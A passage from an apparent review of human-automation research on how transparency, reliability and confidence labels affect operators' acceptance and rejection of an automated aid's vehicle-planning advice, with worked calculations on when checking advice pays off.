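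The agent was wrong equally often with every display, so higher trust was not in itself better calibrated. The display that produced the highest trust in the agent's decisions also led people to reject its wrong decisions most often. Perhaps people are more willing to trust an agent when they can see for themselves where it may be mistaken.

Response time and workload did not increase with transparency, and participants rated the two fuller displays as more usable. Mercado and colleagues concluded that transparency had improved performance without the added time and effort found in earlier research. That conclusion applies most safely to operators who can give a decision their full attention. According to Bhaskara, participants in Mercado's study monitored the vehicles before the mission objective arrived, whereas those in Wright and colleagues' convoy simulation had other tasks to do at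 the same time. Bhaskara reports that in the convoy simulation, giving the agent's reason reduced wrong acceptances, but adding the time of the report removed the benefit.

### What it meant to reject Plan A

The master's thesis *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) points out that participants could not change either plan or reject both. Someone who disliked both plans had to choose the one that seemed less bad. Some choices that the researchers counted as acceptances may therefore have come from people who disagreed with the agent.

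The forced choice also let participants reject Plan A without working out an alternative, because Plan B was already on the screen and was right whenever Plan A was wrong. In the field, an operator who rejects advice may have to plan the alternative by hand while other robots wait, so some operators might accept a doubtful plan to avoid the work. Correct rejection rates from a two-plan task are therefore likely to be higher than the same display would produce when operators have to plan the alternative themselves.

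With only two options, people can also be right by luck. A coin toss would reject half of the wrong recommendations, and participants with the plan-only display rejected 55%, so many of them may not have known why Plan A was wrong even when they avoided it.

### When more transparency brought more agreement

Not all later experiments with vehicle-management tasks repeated these results. One that Adella Bhaskara and her colleagues published in 2021 found nearly the opposite. According to the summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), with more transparency, participants were more inclined to agree with the aid, rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations and were worse at telling right advice from wrong.

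People responded to the extra information in both experiments. It improved discernment among Mercado and colleagues' participants and left their tendency to accept roughly unchanged. In the 2021 experiment, it reduced discernment and increased participants' tendency to accept. The 2021 results most directly contradict the earlier study's improvement in correct rejections.

Two further experiments had results between these. Tatasciore and colleagues in 2023, and Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, found that transparency made people both better at telling good advice from bad and more inclined to agree with the advice they got. Most of the benefit came from people accepting right advice more often. They improved less at rejecting wrong advice.

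Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft then found the same combination in their own experiment, in which 131 students completed 200 missions each. In every mission, the participant chose the better of two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. Percentages showed how important each measure was, and symbols on a map marked conditions, such as rain, that would raise or lower a vehicle's scores. The aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to decide and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

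The low-transparency display showed a table with larger rows for the measures to which the aid gave more weight. The high-transparency display also marked the vehicle that the aid rated better on each measure, and showed the aid's calculated scores as bar graphs. Symbols above the bars represented the conditions that the aid had included, each next to the amount that the condition had added or subtracted. A green border surrounded the better bar.

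Participants could find the aid's mistakes by checking this display against the map and a list of alerts. When the aid overlooked a condition, the symbol was missing from the graph, and when it misjudged the size of an effect, the number was wrong. In a tenth of the missions with correct advice, the researchers included mistakes too small to change the answer, so that participants could not rely on rejecting Plan A whenever they spotted an error.

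Participants accepted more correct recommendations with the high-transparency display. They also made correct decisions faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more. But they did not reject more wrong recommendations, even though the screen now showed the evidence against those recommendations. Their overall sensitivity improved because they accepted more correct recommendations, and they became more biased towards agreeing.

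The results may differ from Mercado and colleagues' because participants had to find the evidence against the advice in different places. Mercado and colleagues gave participants this evidence in messages before the agent made its recommendation, so they could read the agent's reasons with the objection already in mind. In the students' task, the evidence was a missing symbol or a wrong number in a graph that otherwise supported the recommendation. The aids' reliability also differed. Tatasciore and her co-authors chose 75% partly because people are more likely to rely on automation when it is more than about 70% reliable. Mercado and colleagues' agent was below that level, so its frequent mistakes may have kept people alert. Later two-plan experiments test the effect of reliability by varying how often the aid is right.

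### How an explanation can persuade without informing

The same graph can expose or hide a mistake, as in this invented mission based on the students' task. Travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 10 minutes and Vehicle 2 needs 12, but rain on Vehicle 1's path adds 5 minutes, so Vehicle 2 will arrive sooner. The aid doesn't account for the rain and recommends Vehicle 1.

With the low-transparency display, the operator has to do the sum and may discover that Vehicle 1 needs 15 minutes. The high-transparency display shows a bar of 10 with a green border beside a bar of 12. An operator who looks for the rain symbol above the shorter bar finds the mistake almost at once, but one who looks only at the bars will think they confirm the recommendation. The bars and the recommendation come from the same faulty calculation, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

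An explanation is informative if it looks sound more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong. Let r be the share of right recommendations whose explanation looks sound to the operator, and w the share of wrong ones. Once the operator has seen a sound-looking explanation,

odds that the advice is right = (odds before the explanation) × r / w.

If an aid is right 75% of the time, the odds that it is right are 3 to 1 before the explanation. The table shows how a sound-looking explanation changes those odds when r is 0.95, for different values of w.

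| Wrong advice that looks sound (w) | Odds that the advice is right | Probability that the advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.60 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.30 | 9.5 to 1 | 90% |

If 90% of wrong recommendations come with a convincing explanation, reading such an explanation should raise the operator's confidence by only about one percentage point. An operator who feels 90% sure afterward has become more confident without learning much about whether the recommendation is right.

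The value of w depends on the operator as well as the display. Someone who compares the symbols in the graph with those on the map will be convinced by fewer wrong recommendations than someone who glances at the green borders. An operator who is busy with another robot may therefore accept a wrong recommendation that they would have caught if they had had time to check the graph.

Persuasion of this kind explains why people agree more often, but it does not fully explain the fall in sensitivity (d′) that Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021. If all advice became equally more convincing, only the threshold would shift. For d′ to fall, people must also lose some of the evidence they had used to tell right advice from wrong. This could happen if they relied on the explanation instead of making a check they would otherwise have made.

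People seem to check an aid's advice less when the aid explains more. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, had participants assign uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect aid. Participants could verify its advice with a calculator, but doing so carried a penalty. Greater transparency made them verify the advice less often and did not make their decisions more accurate.

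Loft and colleagues counted the reduction in checking as a benefit. That is reasonable for the task they tested, because checking was burdensome and doing less of it did not make people less accurate. The reduction would be less reassuring if the aid later began to make mistakes that its explanations did not reveal, because operators would by then be used to not checking.

### Understanding the aid or solving the task

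A transparent display can improve decisions without necessarily making people better judges of the aid. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the display of the agent's reasons listed facts about speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities. These facts explain why the agent preferred Plan A, but a person would also need them to choose between the plans without an agent.

In the earlier example, the agent recommends a boat for its speed after the commander has decided that staying unseen matters more. One participant reads the agent's reason, realises that the agent lacks the commander's latest message, and chooses Plan B instead of the recommended Plan A. Another ignores the recommendation, uses the facts in the text box to work out which vehicle is harder to see, and also chooses Plan B. Both choices count as correct rejections, although only the first participant judged the agent's advice.

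The response times do not show which of the two was more common. Participants did not take longer when they had more to read, which might suggest that solving each mission from scratch was less common. But a display that sets out the relevant facts can also make a problem quicker to solve.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's task reduces the problem somewhat, because participants had the vehicles' original scores, the importance of each measure and the conditions on the map with both displays. The high-transparency display added the aid's calculations and comparisons but no new facts about the mission. It still did some of the participants' arithmetic, so a participant could have chosen a vehicle from the finished scores without thinking about how the aid worked.

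Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing the same extra information to some people with a recommendation and to others without one. If decisions improved equally in both groups, the information about the task would be enough to explain the gain. If the information helped mainly the people who had a recommendation, it more likely worked by helping them understand the aid.

They could also test people's understanding of the aid directly. Bhaskara notes that the experiments in the 2017 review assumed that transparency gives operators a more accurate mental model of how the aid works and behaves, but did not measure whether it does. A test could describe a new mission, ask which plan the agent will recommend, and then ask whether that recommendation is likely to be wrong. Someone who had only solved the missions alone would have no particular advantage in predicting the agent's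 mistakes.

An operator supervising several robots who solves every mission from the displayed facts still spends the time that the aid was supposed to save. Once operators have learned that the agent does not receive the commander's latest messages, they can check those messages first and spend longer on a recommendation only when a message conflicts with it.

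## Accurate and inaccurate aids, with and without explanations

In each of the two-plan experiments above, the aid was equally reliable for every participant, but reliability can affect which error operators make. People who often see an aid fail may doubt it and reject some of its good advice, while people who rarely see it fail have less reason to look closely and may accept the occasional bad recommendation. A display of the aid's reasoning could reduce both errors if it led operators to judge each recommendation and not only the aid's record.

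In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) varied both the aid's reliability and the transparency of its display in the same experiment. They knew of only two earlier studies that had examined both factors together, one on a robot swarm and one on a single robot that accompanied soldiers.

### The aid and its two displays

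The 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 missions. As in the experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, they chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and discoverability. They had 60 seconds to accept the aid's Plan A or choose Plan B, and after each mission they learned whether they and the aid had been right.

Each participant used only one version of the aid. The aid's information was accurate in 65% of missions for about half of them and in 90% for the rest. The researchers did not reveal these figures, but they told the first group that the aid was "only reasonably reliable" and the second that it was highly reliable but not perfect. Differences between the groups may therefore come from the instructions as well as from experience with the aid.

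In this experiment, the researchers counted the aid as unreliable in any mission where it gave inaccurate information, even if Plan A was still the better choice. The 90% reliable aid made errors in 12 of the 120 missions, and not all of those errors made Plan A wrong. The 65% reliable aid made errors in 42 missions. Participants had to judge the information as well as the plan, so they had three possible answers: Plan A with accurate information, Plan A with inaccurate information, or Plan B with inaccurate information.

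Both displays labelled each vehicle "Better" or "Poorer" on each measure and showed the aid's final scores as bars. The fuller display also showed how the aid had calculated these scores, giving the original score and, for each condition the aid had taken into account, a symbol and the amount added or subtracted.

### One mission on both displays

In this invented mission, based on the researchers' task, travel time and discoverability each count for 45% of the decision and fuel for 10%. Lower scores are better. A vehicle is better overall if it wins on measures that make up more than half the total weight. A thunderstorm on Vehicle 2's path adds 14 minutes to its journey, but the aid counts only 10.

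| | Weight | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2, correct score | Vehicle 2, aid's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 45% | 32 | 20 + 14 = 34 | 20 + 10 = 30 |
| Discoverability | 45% | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| Fuel | 10% | 35 | 25 | 25 |

With the correct figures, Vehicle 1 is better on travel time and discoverability, which make up 90% of the weight. With the aid's figures, Vehicle 2 is better on travel time and fuel, which make up 55%, so the aid recommends Vehicle 2 as Plan A.

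On the plainer display, the participant sees a travel time of 32 for Vehicle 1 and 30 for Vehicle 2. Nothing on the graph looks wrong. To find the error, they have to locate the storm on the map, see that it lies on Vehicle 2's path, add 14 to the original 20 and notice that the total isn't 30.

On the fuller display, the bar for Vehicle 2 shows the original 20 minutes, a storm symbol and the 10 minutes that the aid added. The map shows 14 beside the same symbol. The participant can find the error by comparing 10 with 14, without doing the sum, but still has to work out whether the missing four minutes matter. They matter here because the correct total, 34, is more than 32, so the right answer is Plan B with inaccurate information.

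If Vehicle 1 needed 40 minutes instead of 32, the same error would be harmless, because Vehicle 2 would be faster whether the storm delayed it by 10 minutes or 14, and Plan A would be right. A participant who rejected the plan after finding the error would be rejecting good advice for a true but irrelevant reason.

### What the fuller display improved

The researchers counted a hit when a participant correctly chose Plan A and correctly judged whether the information was accurate. The average hit rate was .94 with the fuller display and .88 with the plainer one.

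With the plainer display, people who had the 65% aid scored fewer hits than people who had the 90% aid. The published averages and test statistics imply a gap of roughly ten percentage points. With the fuller display, the gap was about two points, small enough to be due to chance. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that transparency had prevented the under-reliance that an unreliable aid usually causes.

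That conclusion depends on what a missed hit means. A participant who accepted a correct plan but overlooked a harmless error in the figures did not score a hit, even though they had not rejected good advice. The 65% aid made more errors, so participants probably had more chances to miss hits this way.

Suppose that half of each aid's errors were harmless. The 65% aid would then recommend the right plan in 99 missions, 21 of them with a harmless error, and the 90% aid in 114 missions, 6 of them with a harmless error. Someone who accepted every right plan but noticed only half of the harmless errors would have a hit rate of .89 with the 65% aid and .97 with the 90% aid. The hit rates would differ by eight points even though the person rejected no right plans.

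The researchers could partly address this problem because 90 of the 120 missions were identical at both levels of reliability, including whether the aid was right. When they analysed only those missions, they found the same effects, some of them stronger. The 65% aid's additional errors therefore cannot explain the whole gap. People who used it did worse even on the identical missions, presumably because of what they had been told or had seen in other missions.

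The analysis doesn't show which part of the answer participants got wrong. A participant who expects errors may under-rely on the aid by choosing Plan B when Plan A is right, or may accept Plan A but wrongly report an error in its figures. Separate error rates for the choice of vehicle and the judgement of the information would show how much good advice participants rejected.

People also made correct decisions faster with the fuller display, taking 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds with the plainer one, and they rated their workload slightly lower. The display made no difference to trust, which averaged 3.14 for the 90% aid and 2.30 for the 65% aid on a scale from 1 to 5. People rated the aid's usability higher with the fuller display, at 64.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 60.3 with the plainer one.

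### Wrong plans that people still accepted

People who used the fuller display still relied too much on the aids. They accepted about a quarter of the wrong plans from the 65% aid and more than a third of those from the 90% aid (correct rejection rates of .76 and .65). The plainer display was no worse in this respect, with a correct rejection rate of .67 for the 90% aid.

The evidence that reliability caused this difference is modest. The difference appeared in a planned comparison, with a p-value of .02 that corresponds to a one-sided test. The wider analysis found no significant effect of reliability on correct rejections (p = .11) and no significant evidence that the effect depended on the display (p = .12). The rates for the 90% aid are also based on very few decisions. If eight of its 12 errors made Plan A wrong, one decision would change a participant's rate by more than 12 percentage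 points.

The 2023 analysis found no significant effect of the display on correct rejections, so it does not support the claim in a later article from the same group, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, that the fuller display improved rejection of wrong advice when reliability was low. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, combined six of the group's experiments on this kind of task and found a similar pattern, in which fuller displays raised hit rates on average but not correct rejection rates.

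A more reliable aid can make operators worse at catching its mistakes and still leave fewer mistakes uncaught, because it makes fewer. If half of each aid's errors made Plan A wrong, a participant with the 65% aid would see 21 wrong plans and, at the rates for the fuller display, accept about five. With the 90% aid, they would see six wrong plans and accept about two, despite the lower correct rejection rate.

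That trade becomes less attractive if the aid fails mainly in unfamiliar conditions, when a robot is also most likely to be lost. Two accepted errors could then do more damage than five ordinary ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people with the more reliable aid had examined the fuller display less carefully. They drew on theories of supervisory monitoring, which hold that people attend to information according to how useful they expect it to be and how much effort it takes to get. On this view, it is sensible to check a reliable aid less, even though some errors get through.

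A short calculation shows why. Let r be the aid's reliability, here the probability that its recommendation is right. Let L be the loss from accepting a wrong recommendation, q the chance that a check catches the error, and c the cost of the check, including the attention it takes away from other robots. An operator who accepts without checking expects to lose

(1 − r) × L.

An operator who checks expects to lose less from wrong advice but pays for the check every time:

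(1 − r) × (1 − q) × L + c.

The check pays when the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when

(1 − r) × q × L > c.

Suppose a wrong plan loses 100 units (L), a check uses 10 units (c), and a check catches 80% of wrong plans (q). Each check then prevents an average loss of 0.35 × 0.8 × 100 = 28 units if the aid is right 65% of the time, and 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units if it is right 90% of the time. The operator should therefore check the first aid and not the second. Checking stops being worthwhile when the aid's reliability, r, reaches 1 − c/(qL), which is 87.5% in this example.

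Checking the 65% aid is 3.5 times as valuable as checking the 90% aid, whatever the values of q and L. In the experiment, the ratio for the choice of vehicle would have differed somewhat, because the 65% and 90% figures describe how often the information was accurate. Participants also had a reason to look for harmless errors, since the researchers asked about them.

The formula assumes that a check never makes an operator reject correct advice. This is too optimistic when checking means solving the mission again. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) used a nearly identical task and found that participants working without advice chose the right vehicle 86% of the time in 20 practice missions.

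Suppose a person working alone has accuracy a and the aid has accuracy r. If both kinds of error are equally serious, someone who always follows their own answer, rather than accepting the aid's, gains (1 − r) × a by correcting its mistakes and loses r × (1 − a) by overruling it when it was right. The net gain is a − r. For a person who is 86% accurate, following their own answer gives 21 more right decisions in every 100 with a 65% aid and 4 fewer with a 90% aid, and it also takes time.

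A person can do better than either policy by treating a disagreement as evidence. If the person's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the chance that the aid is right when the two disagree is

r(1 − a) / [r(1 − a) + (1 − r)a].

| | Aid right 65% of the time | Aid right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a check, with q = 0.8 and L = 100 | 28 units | 8 units |
| Right decisions in 100 when accepting everything | 65 | 90 |
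| Right decisions in 100 when following one's own answer | 86 | 86 |
| Chance that the aid is right when the person disagrees | 23% | 59% |

Someone who works out a mission, disagrees with the 90% aid and accepts its plan anyway may therefore be acting reasonably. If the plan is wrong, the experimenter still counts the decision as overreliance. It would help this person to check again whether they or the aid made the mistake, and the fuller display seems well suited to that because it shows each step separately.

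The calculation also makes it harder to explain why the fuller display did not help with the 90% aid. The display reduced a check to comparing two numbers, which should have lowered c and raised q. If c were 5 units and q, the chance of catching the error, were 90%, a check of the 90% aid would be worth 9 units, more than c. The researchers had expected the display to reduce overreliance for much the same reason, as long as people did at least some checking.

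Some participants may have stopped looking for errors and so never learned that errors had become easier to find. Others may have looked at the steps without understanding them, or taken a detailed calculation as a sign that the answer was sound. Decision times were shortest with the fuller display and the 90% aid, which suggests that people looked less, but a clear display and mostly correct advice would also make a careful check quicker. Gegoff and colleagues note that separating these explanations would require eye tracking, or a display that hides each piece of information until the participant uncovers it.

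### How one visible error lowers confidence

Operators rarely know how reliable an aid really is, so they decide whether to check it based on an estimate of its reliability. In the vehicle task, feedback after every mission gave participants a good basis for that estimate. An operator in the field may not learn for hours whether a route was the best one, and may never learn what would have happened on the route they rejected.

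Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) showed how a robot's visible error affects such estimates. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers and a small ground robot move through a training course. The robot was either 67% or 100% reliable. The soldiers always responded correctly to events on the course, but the less reliable robot sometimes misinterpreted a situation and acted wrongly. The robot always displayed its actions, the reasons for them and the predicted outcome. In some conditions, it also displayed the logic behind its decisions.

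According to the Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019), people who saw a robot make an error rated its reliability lower afterwards, even while it made no further mistakes, and the ratings recovered slowly. They also trusted the robot less than people who had not seen an error, and they stayed less confident in their own assessments of its reliability. Showing the robot's logic did not prevent these effects, and it increased trust only when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

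Recovery should be slow if people adjust their estimate a little after each event. Suppose an observer moves their estimate one tenth of the way towards 100% after every correct action and one tenth of the way towards zero after every error. If they started at 100%, they would drop to 90% after the first error and need seven correct actions to get back to about 95%. Some lasting doubt is also justified, because an observer who has seen one error knows the robot is not perfect.

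If the operator believes a robot is perfect, the formula makes checking it worthless, since 1 − r is zero. If the operator's estimate drops to 90%, a check is worth 8 units in the earlier example. The first visible error may therefore protect an operator against complacency. After several errors in quick succession, the estimate could fall well below the robot's true reliability, and the operator would check too much.

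Participants in this study watched and rated the robot but did not accept or reject its decisions, so the results concern trust and perceived reliability, and any effect on reliance is inferred. Participants also judged only one robot. A supervisor of several robots might see only a few of each robot's actions, so one badly timed glance could have a large effect on how reliable a robot seems.

Correcting people's trust directly may not be enough to change how they use advice. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), feedback meant to calibrate participants' trust did not make them use automated advice more accurately, and it did not add to the benefits of transparency.

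### Higher stakes

The formula predicts that people will check more when a mistake causes a larger loss. Each check takes 10 units, and checking the 90% aid was not worthwhile when a wrong plan lost 100 units. If that loss doubles to 200 units, a check is worth 16 units, more than the 10 it takes.

Loft and colleagues tested the effect of stakes in the experiment where participants could check advice with a calculator for a small penalty. They used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others. For high-risk decisions, people used the calculator more and were more likely to reject wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload. The researchers did not think the extra work was necessarily a problem, because people caught more errors.

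High-risk decisions also took longer, but greater transparency removed that delay. Transparency also made people use the calculator less, so some of the time saved may have come from skipping checks on the decisions where mistakes were most serious.

The first experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues did not find the same response to risk. Seventy-three students each completed 150 missions with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Each mission was labelled low or high risk, and wrong choices reduced the participant's bonus more in high-risk missions. Risk had no significant effect on how often people accepted right advice, how often they rejected wrong advice or how long they took. When they could choose between a plainer and a fuller display, they chose the fuller one in 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk missions, which was not a significant difference.

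One possible reason is that participants thought the stakes were too low to matter, but the researchers considered this unlikely because the same method of varying risk had worked for Loft and colleagues. The way participants could check for errors may be a better explanation. The calculator was a separate tool with a known price, so participants who wanted to be more careful could use it more often. In the later experiment, being more careful meant examining the same screen more closely, with at most 24 seconds to decide, so wanting to avoid errors may not have helped participants find more of them.

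### Less time to check

Time pressure can affect both sides of the formula. An operator who cannot finish a check is less likely to catch an error, so q falls. If another robot is waiting, each second of checking also prolongs its wait, so c rises. Either change makes it more sensible to accept the advice unchecked, although the advice is no more likely to be right.

Tatasciore and Loft gave participants 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the vehicle task. With 12 seconds, people used the aid's advice less accurately and rated their workload higher. The more transparent display did not offset these effects. People need time to compare an explanation with the map, even when the display presents it clearly.

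The shorter deadline of 12 seconds gave people less time than they usually took when they had plenty. In the practice missions of the 2025 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people took an average of 17.5 seconds to make correct decisions without advice. In the 2023 experiment, which had a fuller display, the average was still 13.5 seconds. The shorter deadline would therefore have cut off many decisions that people might otherwise have checked properly.

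Supervising several robots can create such deadlines even if nobody sets them. If each robot needs one decision a minute, a supervisor of four robots has 15 seconds per decision. In the 2023 experiment, that would have been enough time for the average decision with the fuller display, but not with the plainer one, which took 18.0 seconds. A fifth robot reduces the time to 12 seconds, the deadline at which accuracy fell. These averages come from people who had nothing else to do, so a supervisor who has to find their place again after each switch between robots would run out of time with fewer robots.

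## Showing the aid's uncertainty and confidence

A supervisor with only 12 seconds for each decision cannot check every recommendation, and would do best to check the ones most likely to be wrong. An aid's average reliability doesn't help identify them, because it is the same for every recommendation. A display could help by showing how confident the aid is in the current recommendation, or what is uncertain about the plan.

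### Reliability, confidence and uncertainty

Average reliability is how often the aid's recommendations are right over a long run. An operator can use it to choose a general policy, such as checking everything or checking nothing. Confidence is the aid's estimate of the probability that one recommendation is right. Uncertainty about a projected outcome concerns something the plan depends on, such as how long a search will take or how much fog will slow a boat.

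A recommendation can be certain to be right even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the boat in Plan A needs 20 minutes to arrive, the boat in Plan B needs 30, and only speed matters. If fog could delay Plan A's boat by up to 5 minutes, Plan A is still certain to be faster. If fog could delay it by 0 to 20 minutes, with every delay equally likely, Plan A is faster only half the time. A display could describe both cases as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", and the operator would have to work out whether the fog affects the choice.

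The sentence does tell the operator what to check, though, and an operator with a fresh weather report could resolve the uncertainty. A confidence figure of 50% shows that the recommendation needs checking but not what to check. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft make a similar distinction in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, and expected the two kinds of information to work best together. Low confidence would prompt operators to examine the aid's reasoning, and a transparent display would help them find any mistake.

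Showing an aid's uncertainty or confidence is useful only if the aid shows high confidence more often when its advice is right than when it is wrong. An aid that is right 75% of the time could display "75% confident" beside every recommendation. The figure would be perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor could not use it to decide which recommendations to check.

### Pilots and an icing aid

Showing an aid's continuously updated confidence looked promising in an experiment with pilots. McGuirl and Sarter argued in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006) that operators misjudge aids partly because they know only the aids' overall reliability. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its current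 confidence.

The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

The confidence display separated good advice from bad well. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the aid was right 89% of the time when it showed high confidence and only 25% of the time when it showed low confidence. Many pilots reported that they rejected all low-confidence advice. This rule works when most such advice is wrong, but pilots who followed it also rejected the 25% that was right.

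Later studies had mixed results. Wiczorek and Manzey found that alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high", had benefits over alarms with only two levels. Bartlett and McCarley had people judge whether blue or orange dots dominated an image, with help from an automated aid. People used the aid no better when it showed how certain it was, whether as a numerical rating, as odds or as a percentage.

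### "Somewhat" and "highly" confident

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested confidence labels in their 2024 experiment, in which participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles with help from an aid that was right 75% of the time. Of the 131 participants, 67 saw a label with each recommendation and 64 did not. Everyone completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency display.

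The label described the aid as either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The researchers told participants that these meant 60% and 90% confident. They assigned the labels to missions at random, in proportions that made both figures accurate.

| Per 100 missions | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Somewhat confident" | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| "Highly confident" | 45 | 5 | 90% |
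| All missions | 75 | 25 | 75% |

Four fifths of the wrong recommendations therefore had the lower label, but so did two fifths of the right ones.

The next table compares participants without labels to those with them, then shows how the second group responded to each label. It averages the results across the two displays.

| | No labels | Labels, all missions | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
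|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 11.1 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload rating, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

The first two columns are almost identical, with no significant differences between them. Labels also made no significant difference to trust or to how usable people found the aid.

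The last two columns show that participants did pay attention to the labels. When the aid was only "somewhat confident", they accepted fewer right recommendations, rejected more wrong ones, took longer and found the work harder. The differences were all significant except the one in sensitivity. Each participant saw only five wrong "highly confident" recommendations with each display, so individual rates are rough, but the 64% in the last column is an average across 67 people and is more dependable.

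The confidence labels did not make the high-transparency display, which showed the aid's calculations, more useful. On "somewhat confident" missions, participants rejected 75% of wrong recommendations with that display and 74% with the low-transparency one. If low confidence had led people to check the aid's calculations, the high-transparency display should have helped most on these missions.

### Using a cue without gaining from it

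The labels changed how readily participants accepted advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants accepted more of both good and bad advice on "highly confident" missions and less of both on "somewhat confident" missions. The researchers suggest that the two changes roughly cancelled out because each label appeared on half of the missions.

At the rates in the table, participants made about 84 correct decisions in 100 without labels. With labels, they made about 41 in the 50 "somewhat confident" missions and 44 in the 50 "highly confident" ones, or 85 in total.

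Shifting the threshold still made sense, because the two labels marked advice of different reliability. The gain was small partly because the labels were a weaker guide than the participants' own judgement. An operator who accepted all the "highly confident" recommendations and no others would accept 60% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, whereas participants without labels already had a d′ of 2.0.

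Participants also underused the "highly confident" label, still rejecting too much of the advice that carried it. In the signal detection model, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the odds that the advice is wrong, divided by d′. For these participants, that is about −0.2 on "somewhat confident" missions and −1.2 on "highly confident" ones. Their actual criterion was close to the best value on "somewhat confident" missions, but only −0.53 on "highly confident" ones.

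In 50 "highly confident" missions, participants caught about three of the five wrong recommendations and rejected about four of the 45 right ones. Accepting all 50 without checking would have given 45 correct decisions instead of 44 and saved most of the 10 seconds spent on each decision. Checking was still worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation was more than about 1.3 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

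These participants had no other task to do. Tatasciore and her co-authors point out that in the earlier studies where graded information helped, people also had a second task without automation. They suggest that people may depend more on confidence information when they have less time to verify advice. Supervisors of several robots are in that position, so they may benefit from graded information even though these participants did not.

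### How informative a confidence cue must be

A confidence label can change a decision on its own only if it moves the probability that the advice is right past the point where rejecting becomes better. Let p be that probability, and let k be how many times worse it is to accept wrong advice than to reject right advice. An operator with no other information should reject when

p < k / (1 + k).

If both errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the operator should reject advice that is less than 50% likely to be right. The 2024 labels meant that a plan was 60% or 90% likely to be right, so an operator who could see only the label should have accepted every plan, as they should have without labels. Rejecting plans with the lower label would be justified only if accepting a wrong plan was more than 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a right one. In the icing experiment, low confidence meant the advice was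 right 25% of the time, well below the 50% threshold.

The table compares the two sets of labels for an aid that is right 75% of the time overall. In the last column, about 22 of every 100 recommendations have the low label, which keeps the average at 75%. The second row assumes an operator with a d′ of 2, about the same as the participants in 2024. It also assumes that the operator always uses the best threshold and that the operator's own impression of the advice is independent of the label.

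| Correct decisions in 100 | No labels | Labels meaning 60% and 90% | Labels meaning 25% and 89% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who cannot judge the advice | 75 | 75 | 86 |
| Operator with a d′ of 2 | 87 | 89 | 91 |

Even people who used the 2024 labels perfectly would therefore have made only one or two more correct decisions in 100. A gain that small could easily go undetected with about 65 people in each group, because people's acceptance rates for correct advice typically differed from the average by 6 to 8 percentage points. The labels in the icing experiment could have helped pilots much more, especially those who had no good way to check the advice.

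The icing experiment also used instructor pilots rather than students, and the pilots could see whether their response was working and change it. The students could not undo a wrong choice of vehicle. Updated confidence is more valuable when an operator can still act on it.

Even when a confidence label is too weak to justify rejecting advice, it can help the operator decide which advice to check. In the earlier example, a check used 10 units and caught 80% of wrong plans, each of which would lose 100 units. With the 2024 labels, 40% of "somewhat confident" plans are wrong, so checking one is worth 0.40 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 units. Only 10% of "highly confident" plans are wrong, so checking one is worth 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units. Since a check uses 10 units, the operator should check the "somewhat confident" plans and accept the "highly confident" ones.

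| Policy over 100 missions | Checks | Wrong plans accepted | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 25 | 2,500 units |
| Check everything | 100 | 5 | 1,500 units |
| Check only "somewhat confident" advice | 50 | 9 | 1,400 units |

The labels reduce the total loss only slightly, but they halve the number of checks. Fewer checks would be the main benefit to someone supervising several robots, though a count of correct decisions would not measure it. Operators get this benefit only if they stop checking the "highly confident" recommendations, and the students were less than two seconds faster on those than on the others.

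### Uncertain outcomes in plans for several vehicles

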